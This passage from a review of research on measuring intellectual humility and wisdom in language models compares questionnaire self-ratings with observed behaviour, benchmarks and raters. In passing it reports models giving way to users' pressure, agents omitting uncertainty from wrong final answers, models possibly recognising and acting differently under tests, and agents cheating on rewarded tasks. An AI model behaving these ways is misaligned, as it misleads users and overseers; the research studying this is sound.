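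These questionnaires may fail because human traits are the wrong terms for describing models. Contreras tested this explanation with five factors found in items about things language models do, such as giving disclaimers and refusing requests. The scale for each factor had an alpha of at least .93 across the 25 models. If even these items don't predict the behaviors they describe, the use of human traits doesn't explain the failure.

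To measure what the models do, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five factors, and three language-model judges rated all 2,500 replies.

The models' self-descriptions correlated .09 on average with the human ratings (95 percent interval −.07 to +.18). But each reply had only two or three raters, who often disagreed, and noisy ratings would hide even a perfect relationship. The usual remedy is the correction for unreliability, applied earlier to Webster's and Ardelt's wisdom scales:

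corrected r = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Guardedness, which covers caution and a readiness to refuse, shows how this works. The self-ratings from the first 15 runs correlated .975 with those from the last 15, which serves as the reliability of the questionnaire score. For the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves, correlated the halves across models and adjusted for their smaller size, which gave .62. The observed correlation was −.14, so the corrected one is

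−.14 / √(.975 × .62) = −.14 / .78 = −.18

Even with perfect measures, we would not expect models that call themselves cautious to look more cautious to readers. These results cover all five factors.

| | Self-ratings and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
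| Boldness | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 | .71 |

The correction increases the uncertainty as well as the correlation. The 95 percent interval for guardedness widens from [−.49, +.16] to about [−.63, +.21]. For verbosity, the upper end of the interval becomes 1.26, which is impossible for a correlation, so the .71 is evidence only that the relationship may be strong. The correction also does not remove systematic error. If post-training had taught every model to describe itself as careful, the self-ratings would be highly reliable but still uninformative.

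The mismatch is large for some models. Llama 4 Maverick's self-ratings were slightly below average for guardedness, but readers rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-ratings were 2.0 standard deviations below average, while readers rated it slightly above average.

The result for guardedness is less settled than the table suggests. Readers rated the caution of every reply, even when the request gave little reason for caution. On the four requests meant to bring out caution, self-ratings and human ratings correlated at +.35 (interval −.05 to +.62). Restricting the analysis this way leaves only six to nine ratings per model, and the same restriction changed the correlation for responsiveness from +.18 to −.42, so both changes may be noise. A test of a humility scale would need many more situations in which a humble model and an arrogant one would act differently.

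An earlier version of Contreras's paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness across all the requests. That correlation resulted from wrongly averaging items that count towards a factor with items that count against it. The faulty guardedness score correlated −.42 with the correct one.

The language-model judges agreed fairly well with the human raters about the models' behaviour (.51 on average). On responsiveness, the self-ratings correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ones. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = .04) and comes from one of five possible tests, so it may not replicate. If it does, a shared idea of how a good assistant sounds affects both how language models describe themselves and how they rate each other. A researcher who checked a humility scale only against such judges could then find good agreement that human raters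 wouldn't confirm.

### Questions about one behaviour

Even Contreras's items ask about general habits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team behind *The Personality Illusion*, asked in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* whether more specific questions would predict behaviour better. They took their questions from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's actions follow from their intentions, and that those intentions depend on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have.

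Such questions name the behaviour and the situation. A Big Five item might ask whether the respondent is cautious, while the equivalent here asks whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in this game. Each set of questions came in two versions that described different approaches, such as judging independently or deferring to others when uncertain.

The researchers gave 11 models the same four kinds of task as before. In one condition, the task followed the questions in the same conversation, and in the other it came in a separate one. The researchers didn't tell the models to act consistently with their answers. The table shows the correlations between answers and behaviour, calculated within each model and then averaged. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one condition matched its behaviour in the other.

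| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +.67 | +.53 | +.45 |
| Sycophancy | +.47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | +.22 | +.12 | +.41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | +.98 |

Within one conversation, models' answers to two kinds of task-specific question had an average correlation of +.40 with their behavior on honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking tasks. Including implicit bias lowers the average to +.25. The best Big Five trait for each of the first three tasks had a correlation of only +.06 or +.07. For Qwen3-235B, the one model that had stood out in *The Personality Illusion*, the correlation was +.72 with the task-specific questions but only about +.08 with the Big Five, so its earlier success may have been luck.

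When the models played characters, their Big Five scores were about as reliable as people's, with average alphas between .79 and .86, but the scores still predicted nothing within a model. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that broad inventories are the wrong tool for predicting particular behaviour. Their results support that, but the column for separate conversations shows that specific questions aren't enough either.

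### When the questionnaire changes the behaviour

A model's questionnaire answers can match its behaviour for two reasons. Training may have given the model a stable disposition, such as a tendency to keep its position when challenged, that affects both its answers and its behaviour. The other reason is priming, in which the questions and answers remain in the text the model is continuing and push its behaviour in the same direction. Both produce a correlation within one conversation, but only a disposition can produce one across separate conversations.

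For sycophancy, the cause was clearly priming. These are the average rates at which the models gave up their own answer to a dilemma after someone disagreed.

| What came earlier in the conversation | Gave up their answer |
|---|---|
| Questions about judging independently | 0% |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain | 43% |
| A Big Five inventory | 17% |
| No questionnaire | 55% |

Every questionnaire made the models less sycophantic, including one that never mentioned disagreement and one about deferring to others. Users don't normally give a model a questionnaire before they disagree with it, so the bottom row is the relevant one for them. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave in most of the time without questions about independence, but hardly ever after answering them. All three would have passed a safety test that asked about sycophancy and then measured it in the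 same conversation.

The scoring can produce a correlation without any change in behaviour, so the results that remained after separation need a closer look. Kocielnik and colleagues scored how well the model's behaviour fitted whichever approach the questions described. Suppose a model sorts names with the same bias every time, but agrees more strongly with questions about sorting them without bias (6 out of 7) than with questions about sorting them by intuition (3 out of 7). Its behaviour might score .1 for fit with the unbiased approach and .9 for fit with the intuitive one. Agreement is higher where the fit is worse, so the correlation is strongly negative even though the model's behaviour never changed.

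Something like this probably explains the result for implicit bias, where behaviour hardly changed between conditions. The researchers interpret the negative correlation as a sign that models which intend most strongly to be fair show more bias, as sometimes happens in people who try to suppress a prejudice. But they found a weak positive relationship (+.16) between changes in the answers and changes in the bias itself. It is safer to conclude that the models answered that they would sort without bias but still showed bias.

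Honesty is the most encouraging case and the closest to intellectual humility, since the questions were about matching one's confidence to the evidence, but the correlation of +.53 comes mostly from three models. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations between +.86 and +.97, while seven of the other eight were at +.15 or below. The observations also formed two clusters, one for each version of the questions, at least when the task was in the same conversation. The correlation may therefore show that these models prefer well-founded confidence to unchanging confidence and act accordingly, but it wouldn't show that a slightly higher rating goes with slightly better behaviour.

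Across all four tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior when the two were measured in separate conversations. Having the models play 30 different characters made their answers more stable but didn't restore the correlation in any of the other nine models.

### How well people's answers predict their behaviour

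Rejecting a questionnaire for models because of correlations that psychologists accept for people would be unfair. According to the reviews that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, people's broad traits rarely correlate more than about .20 with a specific behaviour, while their intentions to do a specific thing correlate about .47 with doing it. The models' correlation of +.40 within one conversation is close to .47. But people usually act on an intention later and in another setting, so the models' correlation across separate conversations is the fairer comparison.

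A correlation of .20 is of little use for comparing two respondents. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, the one with the higher score also shows more of the behaviour in a share of cases equal to

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This gives 53 percent for Contreras's average correlation of .09 and 56 percent for a correlation of .20, where guessing would give 50 percent. Even a correlation of .40 gives only 63 percent.

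Weak correlations are also hard to detect in small samples. A study needs about 194 respondents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20. Contreras had 25 models, and the other studies had between 11 and 25, so none of them can rule out that a given trait predicts behaviour in models about as weakly as it does in people. Contreras's average over five factors is more precise, and the upper end of its interval, .18, is just below the human figure.

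For Contreras's study, however, a better human comparison is the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by those who know them, since in both cases observers judge the same qualities. Alfano's team found agreement of .28 to .47 on a humility scale, well above the .09 in Contreras's study. Part of the gap is probably because acquaintances have had years to form an opinion, while Contreras's raters read single replies.

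A humility scale that failed to predict models' behaviour would be doing about as badly as it sometimes does in people, judging by the results from Westbrook and Hanel's team. Taking this into account makes the comparison between models and people fairer, but it doesn't make the score any more informative about a model.

### What to expect from a humility scale

None of these studies used a humility or wisdom scale, so what they imply for such a scale depends on which of their measures it most resembles. The six-item scale by Leary and colleagues is about as broad as a Big Five inventory. Its item "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", for example, doesn't specify a situation or an action. Items on the Specific Intellectual Humility Scale specify a topic but not what the respondent would do. The wisdom scales are even more general, and for an item such as "I remain calm under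 pressure" it is hard to decide which model behaviour would count as a test of it. On this evidence, all of these scales should predict particular behaviour poorly.

Humility is also a quality that people admire, which makes self-ratings of it harder to trust. Contreras cites research on people showing that self-ratings agree best with other people's ratings when a trait is easy to see and carries little praise or blame. Verbosity fits that description and was the only factor with a sizeable correlation. But self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12), so the self-ratings may reflect a habit of adding unrequested material but not length. Readers could easily see guardedness, but developers train models to be careful, and the self-ratings didn't match what readers saw. Humility is probably harder to see than guardedness and at least as likely to attract praise.

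Some evidence suggests that questionnaire scores may predict differences between models. Across the 11 models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, those that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks on average (a standardised slope of .63), as one would expect. The researchers suggest that self-reports may therefore help in choosing between models, even though they don't predict how one model's behaviour changes. A claim that a model is humble needs this kind of comparison. But the neuroticism result came from one of eight such tests with the Big Five, and another significant result, for openness and implicit bias, was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Contreras made the same kind of comparison with more than twice as many models and found almost no relationship.

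The most promising approach is to ask about a specific action in a specific situation, for example "If a user points out a wrong step in my calculation, I intend to check it and correct my answer". A second item could be about whether the model intends to keep its answer when a user objects without giving a reason. A researcher would have to test the behaviour in separate conversations, so that the questions couldn't prime it. They would also need to compare models with each other, because nearly all the correlations in Kocielnik and colleagues' study describe changes within one model.

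Specific wording does not guarantee that a questionnaire will predict behaviour. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behaviour poorly even when the question described the situation. To correct an error that a user has pointed out, a model also has to adjust its confidence to the evidence while someone is disagreeing with it. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, answers and behaviour were linked in a few models when the task was to adjust confidence to the evidence, but the link disappeared when someone disagreed with the model.

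## Testing humility and wisdom through conduct

To validate a humility scale, researchers need a record of humble behaviour to compare it against, so they must first decide what a humble model does. An intellectually humble model, by definition, recognises that it may be wrong and revises its answers for good reason, but other habits can look much the same in a transcript.

### Four replies to one objection

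Suppose a model says that 15 percent of 80 is 14. The user objects that it's 16, because 10 percent is 8 and 5 percent is half of that. The user's steps are correct, but they add up to 12, so both answers are wrong.

| Habit | Reply |
|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | "I'd put the chance that 14 is right at 30 percent." |
| Hedging | "Percentages can be tricky, so please double-check." |
| Giving way to pressure | "You're right, it's 16. Sorry about that." |
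| Revising for good reason | "Your steps are right, but 8 and 4 make 12." |

Only the last reply depends on the user's reasons. If the user had concluded 12, the last two habits would have led to the same answer, so a test in which the user is always right can't separate them. It also needs cases where the model is right and the objection is bad. The researcher can then subtract one rate from the other:

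revision score = P(revises | wrong answer, sound objection) − P(revises | right answer, unsound objection)

A model that always gives way scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never changes its answer scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that corrects 80 percent of its errors and abandons 10 percent of its correct answers scores .70.

Measuring calibration requires many answers. A model's "30 percent" is calibrated if about 30 percent of the answers it gives with that confidence are right, whereas models hedge right and wrong answers alike. Calibration and revising answers for good reason are both part of humility, but a model can do one without the other.

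Humility can also mean getting help. The 2026 journal version of *Imagining and building wise machines* gives the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. A model with access to tools can do something similar by looking up a fact before it answers.

### Agents that meet conflicting evidence

The most direct test of this kind uses agents, which are language models that search the web, run code and work through a task in many steps. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Some questions came with two passages that contradicted each other. Others came from GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three collections of hard research tasks. From these collections, the researchers picked questions where the model had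 given a wrong answer from memory and stood by it when asked again, so an agent that searched properly would probably find evidence against its own belief.

GPT-5 judged the transcripts, and the researchers calculated three scores:

- *Identify* measures how well an agent's remarks during the task separate questions with a conflict from control questions.
- *Solve* is the share of noticed problems after which the agent tried something new with a tool and finished the task.
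- *Escalate* is the share of wrong answers in which the final message told the user about a specific uncertainty.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 out of 100 for Identify on BrowseComp but zero for Escalate. These are approximate counts for some of the agents, calculated from the published percentages and sample sizes.

| Agent | Tasks | Questions with a conflict | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that named an uncertainty |
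|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | BrowseComp | 116 | 52 | 0 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | GAIA | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | GAIA | 49 | 24 | 0 |
| Qwen-Agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | GAIA | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Nemotron (8B) | BrowseComp | 940 | 862 | 353 |

Claude Code's Escalate score of 50 percent on GAIA therefore rests on two answers, while its zero on BrowseComp rests on about 52.

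Sun and colleagues conclude that more accurate agents are less likely to admit uncertainty when they are wrong. Their fitted curve for Escalate falls from about 38 percent at low accuracy to under 10 percent at high accuracy. But accuracy doesn't explain some of the largest differences. On the questions with contradictory passages, all four agents with results got only 3 to 6.5 percent right. Yet GPT-5 named an uncertainty in 3.3 percent of its wrong answers, and the small Nemotron model did so in 68 percent.

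Escalate is also narrower than humility. A message has to name a particular disagreement or alternative answer to count, so the judge is told not to accept "I don't know", "insufficient data" or "please verify". This rule denies credit for empty hedging, but it also fails an agent that searches, finds nothing and plainly admits it. Some of Claude Code's 52 wrong answers may have been admissions of this kind. A bare answer fails too, even though the tasks require a final answer in a set format.

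Identify has the opposite problem. The judge credits an agent for naming a fact it couldn't find, but on a control question this counts as a false alarm. For most agents, the controls from the research tasks are largely questions on which the model had no firm belief, where noticing a missing fact is sensible. The score also penalizes constant doubt less than intended. On GAIA, Nemotron scored 57 on 93 conflict questions and 34 controls, while an agent that reported a problem every time would have scored 85.

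The researchers then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions, asking them to name any conflict and state any remaining uncertainty in the final answer. On MoNaCo, Escalate rose from 1.6 to 60.7 percent for GPT-5 and from 13.9 to 60.8 percent for Claude Code. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 percent. These models can evidently report uncertainty when asked, but the researchers asked for almost exactly what the judge rewards, so the rise is better evidence that the models follow instructions than that they are humble. The rise also means that a criterion measured under one set of instructions may not describe the same model under another.

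### Knowing what one doesn't know

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025, on 15 abilities that it groups under "awareness". Two of the tests concern the limits of a model's knowledge. Both use 453 very hard exam questions, each asked five times.

In the first test, the model answers a question and states its confidence. The researchers sort the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

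ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in band m, n is the total, and the other two terms are the share of correct answers and the average confidence in that band. The score is 1 − ECE. A model that gets 40 percent of the questions right and always states 40 percent confidence gets a perfect score, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

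In the second test, the model answers the question in one conversation and says in another whether it can solve it. It gets a point for saying yes when its answer was right or no when it was wrong. Because the questions are hard, a model can score well by always saying no. If it answers a quarter of them correctly, it scores 75 out of 100. The benchmark lists 20.2 as the score for random guessing, but tossing a coin for yes or no would give 50 whatever the model's accuracy. A score above 20.2 is therefore not evidence that a model knows its limits. It would be better to report how often the model says yes on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong.

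Li and colleagues compared the models with 36 people (high-school students, PhD students and engineers). On self-awareness, even the lowest-scoring group outscored the median model by 50.6 percent. But the self-awareness score averages a test of knowledge limits, which had only 15 questions in the human version, and a test of recognising one's own writing. Nobody in the main human sample took the writing test. The researchers gave every group 100 percent on it because three people in a pilot had scored 100 percent.

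The benchmark also asks models to rate 18 statements from a self-report questionnaire, the Metacognition Self-Assessment Scale, including one about recognising and accepting one's limitations. Across the 18 models, scores on this scale correlated negatively with most of the other abilities. The scale doesn't measure humility, and 18 models is a small sample, but the result doesn't support the idea that models that rate themselves higher perform better. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat a high self-rating as a sign of ability and include it in each model's metacognition score. A researcher who validated a questionnaire against that score would partly be checking one questionnaire against another.

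### Scenarios based on HEXACO

A situational judgment test, which employers use to select staff, describes a realistic problem and asks which of several responses the respondent would choose. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) built one for police work. Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios, each with six reasonable responses that represent the six HEXACO traits, and GPT-4.1 produced variations. Models, mainly the small Gemma 3 4B, then chose responses while playing police officers with different backgrounds and styles.

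The choices correlated between .25 and .35 with HEXACO self-ratings of the same trait. Yost and colleagues regard this as typical for two valid measures of one trait, but the two share only 6 to 12 percent of their variance. The choices predicted results on other tests better than the self-ratings did. For example, agreeable choices correlated .70 with scores on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, while self-rated agreeableness correlated .51.

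Characters who scored higher on Honesty-Humility, by choosing the honest and humble response more often, did better on EmoBench but worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. These results are compatible because honesty in the HEXACO sense is different from factual accuracy, but they are another reason not to use the score as a measure of intellectual humility.

The forced-choice format may also create some of the relationships between traits. If six scores always add up to the same total and vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/5, whatever the respondents are like.

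The scenario accounted for 38.9 percent of the variation in choices and the character for only 3.8 percent on average. A measure of humility would therefore need many scenarios, since a few could easily favour one response for reasons unrelated to humility. Because the models were playing officers, their choices mostly show how they portray a character. The STAR scenarios described earlier asked models for their own advice, which is more direct evidence about the models themselves.

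### Advice-column letters

The best-known attempt to score a model's wisdom was an informal test in 2024. The journalist David Robson asked Igor Grossmann, a psychologist who studies wise reasoning, to run it for a BBC article. Grossmann gave GPT-4 and Claude Opus prompts based on letters to the American advice column Dear Abby that earlier studies had given to people. Three research assistants scored the replies on the four elements of wise reasoning and on a fifth element, the search for a resolution.

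In *Dear AI*, Robson describes GPT-4's reply to a newly married woman who wrote that her husband insists on going to bed at the same time, even when she isn't tired. GPT-4 suggested an open discussion, a compromise on bedtimes and, if necessary, counselling. The reply scored two out of three for each of expecting change, seeking compromise and looking for a resolution, but zero for both intellectual humility and considering other perspectives. The zeros are easy to understand, because GPT-4 had heard only the wife's side, yet it stated that the husband's "controlling behaviour is not healthy" without asking why he wanted this or noting that it couldn't know.

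Both models showed roughly this pattern on the other letters. Grossmann had the impression that they did better than people on several dimensions but not on intellectual humility, though he called the analysis "quick and dirty". The article gives no totals, and no group of people answered the same prompts for comparison. The letters came from a published column, so they may have been in the models' training data. Both models are now long out of date, so the test provides little evidence about current ones.

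A model can agree on a questionnaire that its beliefs may be wrong and still pass judgment on a marriage after reading one letter. Wodziński and colleagues found near-maximum humility ratings in much newer models, but nobody seems to have scored those models' advice in the same way.

The task also doesn't test reasoning about one's own problems, one of the harder parts of wisdom. People tend to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, which psychologists call Solomon's paradox. The letters given to the model are all about someone else, so a disagreement about its own earlier answer would be closer to a personal problem.

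No later study seems to have scored models systematically on the dimensions of wise reasoning, though the closest ones cover parts of it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had teachers, counsellors and other professionals blindly compare advice from models and from Reddit, but on qualities taken from research on good advice rather than wise reasoning. *CLASH* (2025) asked models to judge high-stakes dilemmas from the perspectives of different characters. The models had trouble recognising when a character would be torn between two options, and none was good at both the ambivalent and the clear-cut cases. Within the same family of models, switching on step-by-step reasoning generally helped with the clear-cut cases and hurt with the ambivalent ones. More reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at tolerating uncertainty, which wisdom requires.

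*How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) examined openness to competing values. Chatbots scored well above people on what it calls cognitive pluralism, but only about the same as people on behavioural pluralism, and lower on some moral issues, such as capital punishment. This resembles the gap between humble self-description and conduct, although the chatbots tested, such as ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old.

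### Who scores the replies

Free text avoids rating scales, and models' values have already shown a more human-like structure in their writing than in their ratings. But a rater scoring the text may reward phrases such as "both sides have a point" whether or not they fit the problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that models use such language whatever the problem. Their explanations of six moral dilemmas had nearly the same average level of moral reasoning, from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, whereas people's level changes with the dilemma. This consistency alone doesn't prove that the reasoning is empty, because a respondent who reasoned well about every dilemma would also get similar scores.

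Researchers could test the raters by writing two versions of the same advice, one with humble phrases and one without, and giving each version to different raters. If the humble version scores much higher, the raters are scoring the phrases. Researchers could also change a fact in the letter that should change the advice, and check whether the advice changes.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies use models instead. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024), in *Shadows of wisdom*, compared models such as GPT-4 with expert coders at identifying intellectual humility and perspective-taking in 347 adults' accounts of a conflict at work. A model that matches experts on people's accounts might still misjudge other models' writing because it is polished. Contreras's results point to the same risk, since self-ratings on one factor agreed more closely with model judges than with human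 readers.

Yost and colleagues had people and models rate their scenarios. For realism, GPT-4o-mini gave each of 30 scenarios 5 out of 5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 4.10 and people averaged 3.83. GPT-4.1 wrote the scenarios, so GPT-4o-mini may have favoured a familiar style. But Claude also overrated their ethical tension, giving 4.79 where people gave 3.90, so using a judge from another company doesn't prevent inflated ratings.

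Sun and colleagues checked their judge more carefully. Three people labelled 50 passages for Identify and 50 final answers for Escalate. The GPT-5 judge agreed with their majority on 70 percent of the Identify cases and 72 percent of the Escalate cases, while the people agreed with each other on 76 and 85 percent. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. GPT-5 showed no sign of favouring itself, since the GPT-5 agent had some of the lowest scores. Two judges from other companies agreed with GPT-5 on 86 to 92 percent of these labels. Chance alone would produce high agreement here, because only 11 to 14 percent of cases were positive and the judges could agree on most cases by nearly always saying no. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only .41 to .64.

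A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *AwarenessBench* includes a task that shows a model a piece of text and asks whether it comes from training, evaluation or ordinary use. Of the 13 abilities compared, this was the only one on which the median model did better than people. A model could easily recognise a humility test from an arithmetic question followed by a suspiciously neat objection. Requests from real users, with the objections they made, would be harder to recognise as a test, but the researcher would then have to work out which objections were sound.

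Even a well-scored test covers only part of humility. Sun and colleagues note that their test leaves out resistance to user pressure, numerical confidence and turning down tasks for which an agent lacks the right tools. A researcher validating a questionnaire should therefore compare each group of items with the behaviour it describes. Answers to items about being wrong should be compared with the model's calibration, and answers to items about revising one's views with its responses to sound and unsound objections. For items about respecting opponents, the researcher could check whether the model describes a position it rejects in terms that the position's supporters would accept.

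## Whether human trait concepts apply to a language model

Suppose a model behaved humbly in every test described so far. Its confidence matched its accuracy, it gave up wrong answers for good reasons and kept right ones under pressure, and its questionnaire score predicted all of this. Someone could still object that humility is a trait of people, and that behaving this way doesn't make a model humble. More correlations wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about what "humble" means and what has to exist for the word to apply.

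### The argument from existence

The strictest version of the argument starts from a definition in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and an increase in it makes the mercury rise.

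1. A questionnaire measures humility only if humility exists in the respondents and differences in it cause differences in their answers.
2. Language models have no humility, or none that affects their answers.
3. A humility questionnaire therefore doesn't measure humility in language models, whatever the score.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is hard to establish. In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues call the usual reading of models' scores an "ontological error", meaning a mistake about what exists. They compare personality tests for models to a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

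The comparison to a robot arm's pulse assumes part of what it is meant to show. We know that a robot arm has no pulse because we know what a pulse is and can check the arm for a heart. Nobody knows what humility consists of in a brain, so we can't check a neural network for it in the same way. Sühr and colleagues concede that no one can prove that models lack personality. Most of their argument relies only on the weaker premise that no one has shown that models have the trait. This premise means we can't conclude from a questionnaire score that a model is humble, but it doesn't show that the model isn't humble.

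Showing that a trait exists can take decades. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory separate from short-term memory, and Sühr and colleagues cite experiments up to 1999 that gradually supported the distinction. Research on humility in models has barely started. Hathcoat's *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (2013) points out that under Borsboom's definition, a test can be valid before anyone has evidence for it, and invalid despite much apparent evidence. A humility scale could therefore already measure something real in models before anyone has shown that it does.

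The condition about causes is stricter than it looks. In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the same three researchers argue that a trait that explains differences between people doesn't necessarily explain anything within one person. Hathcoat gives the example of someone whose extraversion never changes. Their extraversion can't explain why their answers vary, because a cause has to vary with its effect. Similarly, if a study of a hundred models found a perfect humility factor, the factor could explain why one model scores higher than another, but it wouldn't show what happens inside a particular model when that model rates an item.

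Researchers who study models have an advantage here because they can change a model's training and see whether its score changes. They could test the causal condition directly with the experiment proposed earlier, training one copy of a model to revise its errors and another to defend them.

### Validity as a property of a use

Many psychologists don't accept that validity depends on the existence of a trait. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, defines validity as the degree of support for a particular interpretation and use of scores, and calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. In the version developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, as Hathcoat describes it, a researcher sets out each step from the score to the conclusion and then tests the steps. More ambitious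 conclusions need stronger evidence. For example, it is fairly easy to show that 20 statistics questions cover what a course taught, but much harder to show that they measure a talent for statistics.

Zhao, in *Measuring the non-existent*, argues that researchers should first establish a test's validity and discuss whether the trait exists later, if at all. For example, a company may use a customer survey to decide whether to change its service. If profits then rise as the survey's developers promised, the survey has served its purpose, even if nobody has a theory of what customer satisfaction is. Researchers can later propose that a trait is real if this helps explain why several useful tests work.

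By this standard, a developer could validly use a humility score to choose a model for a help desk if models with higher scores admit more of their mistakes to customers. The existing questionnaires don't meet this standard either, because studies so far have found little sign that models' scores predict their behaviour. The claim "this model is humble" is also still hard to defend, because it is one of the most ambitious interpretations of the score. Borsboom and Kane disagree about what "valid" means, but neither account supports that claim on present evidence.

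The accounts differ more over a score that predicts behaviour for unknown reasons. Zhao discusses the education researcher Lorrie Shepard's example of the MCAT, the American admission test for medical schools. If applicants take science courses instead of humanities to raise their scores, the test may stop identifying the students most likely to succeed. A humility score could similarly stop predicting behaviour once developers trained their models to do well on it, so anyone relying on it would have to recheck its predictions after each change in training. Knowing what causes the answers would help them judge which changes are likely to make the score less predictive.

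### What each item takes for granted

Whether human trait concepts apply to a language model depends partly on the questionnaire item. Some items apply only to a respondent with a body, a past or a bank account, while others apply to any respondent that takes positions and reacts to reasons. The last column of this table lists suggested rewordings that a researcher could check against a model's behavior.

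| Item | What the respondent needs | Possible version for a model |
|---|---|---|
| "I often think about my personal past." | memories of a life | none |
| "I would get a lot of pleasure from owning expensive luxury goods." | property and pleasure | none |
| "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large." | a use for money | I would not break a rule to get a higher score on a task. |
| "If I want something from someone, I will laugh at that person's worst jokes." | a wish for favours | I praise poor work when the user seems to want praise. |
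| "I tend to feel threatened when others disagree with me…" | feelings that others can hurt | My replies become defensive when a user contradicts me. |
| "I am willing to change my opinions on the basis of compelling reason." | opinions and a response to reasons | the same |

Wisdom questionnaires fit models worst. Glück and colleagues distinguish personal wisdom, which people gain from their own lives, from general wisdom, which is about human life in general and doesn't have to come from personal experience. All three self-report scales in their study measure personal wisdom. In Webster's subscale on critical life experience, seven of the eight items are about whether the respondent has had a certain kind of experience. The eighth is about learning valuable lessons from others, which a system trained on human writing has arguably done. The Berlin task measures general wisdom, so a model's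 answer makes sense even if the model has no life to look back on.

The Honesty-Humility items have a different problem, because a model can get high scores without having resisted any temptation. Six of the ten items on the short scale by Ashton and Lee are about wealth, luxury goods, a bribe, stolen money, counterfeit money, or flattery to get a raise. A model with no use for money or a job can truthfully give the honest answer to all six. If it then chooses the midpoint on the other four, it averages

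(6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / 10 = 4.2

Peereboom and colleagues' British sample averaged 3.58. Lee and Ashton describe people with low scores on the fairness facet as willing to gain by cheating or stealing, which only makes sense if there is something to gain. The idea behind the facet may still apply to models, because an agent rewarded for completing tasks can cheat on them. But a question about counterfeit money is a poor way to find out whether it would cheat.

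Five of the 22 items on Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale are about feeling attacked, threatened, small or insignificant. The response scale has no "does not apply" option. A model without feelings could strongly disagree with all five and get 25 points, or choose the midpoint because the items make no sense for it and get 15. Ten of the 110 possible points would then depend on how the model expresses that it has no feelings.

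The scale's openness items apply most plausibly to a language model. They require it to have opinions only in the sense that it makes claims, draws conclusions from them and sometimes replaces them. Researchers can test its willingness to revise those claims without settling whether it also believes them the way a person does.

### When the accurate answer sounds arrogant

One item on the same scale states that other people usually have "more to learn" from the respondent than the other way round. Agreeing lowers the humility score. But a leading model answers questions on most academic subjects better than most of its users would, so the statement may be true of the model.

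The scoring makes sense for people because they are comparing themselves with each other. If we could rank everyone by how much they have to teach, only the upper half could truthfully agree, so if nearly everyone agreed, many would be overrating themselves. But nearly every leading model could be right to agree when comparing itself with its users. A person and a model that are equally humble would then give different answers, which violates measurement invariance. The same problem arises when human experts compare themselves with laypeople, but experts are a minority of the people the scale was written for.

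Another reverse-scored item says that when the respondent is really confident in a belief, "there is very little chance that belief is wrong". A calibrated model that is right 98 percent of the time when it is really confident should agree, but it loses points for doing so. An overconfident model would also agree, wrongly, and get the same score. If an accurate model answers 4 to both of these items and gives the humblest answer to the other four in the subscale on overconfidence, it scores 24 out of 30. A model that gives the humblest answer to all six scores 30, even if two of its answers are false.

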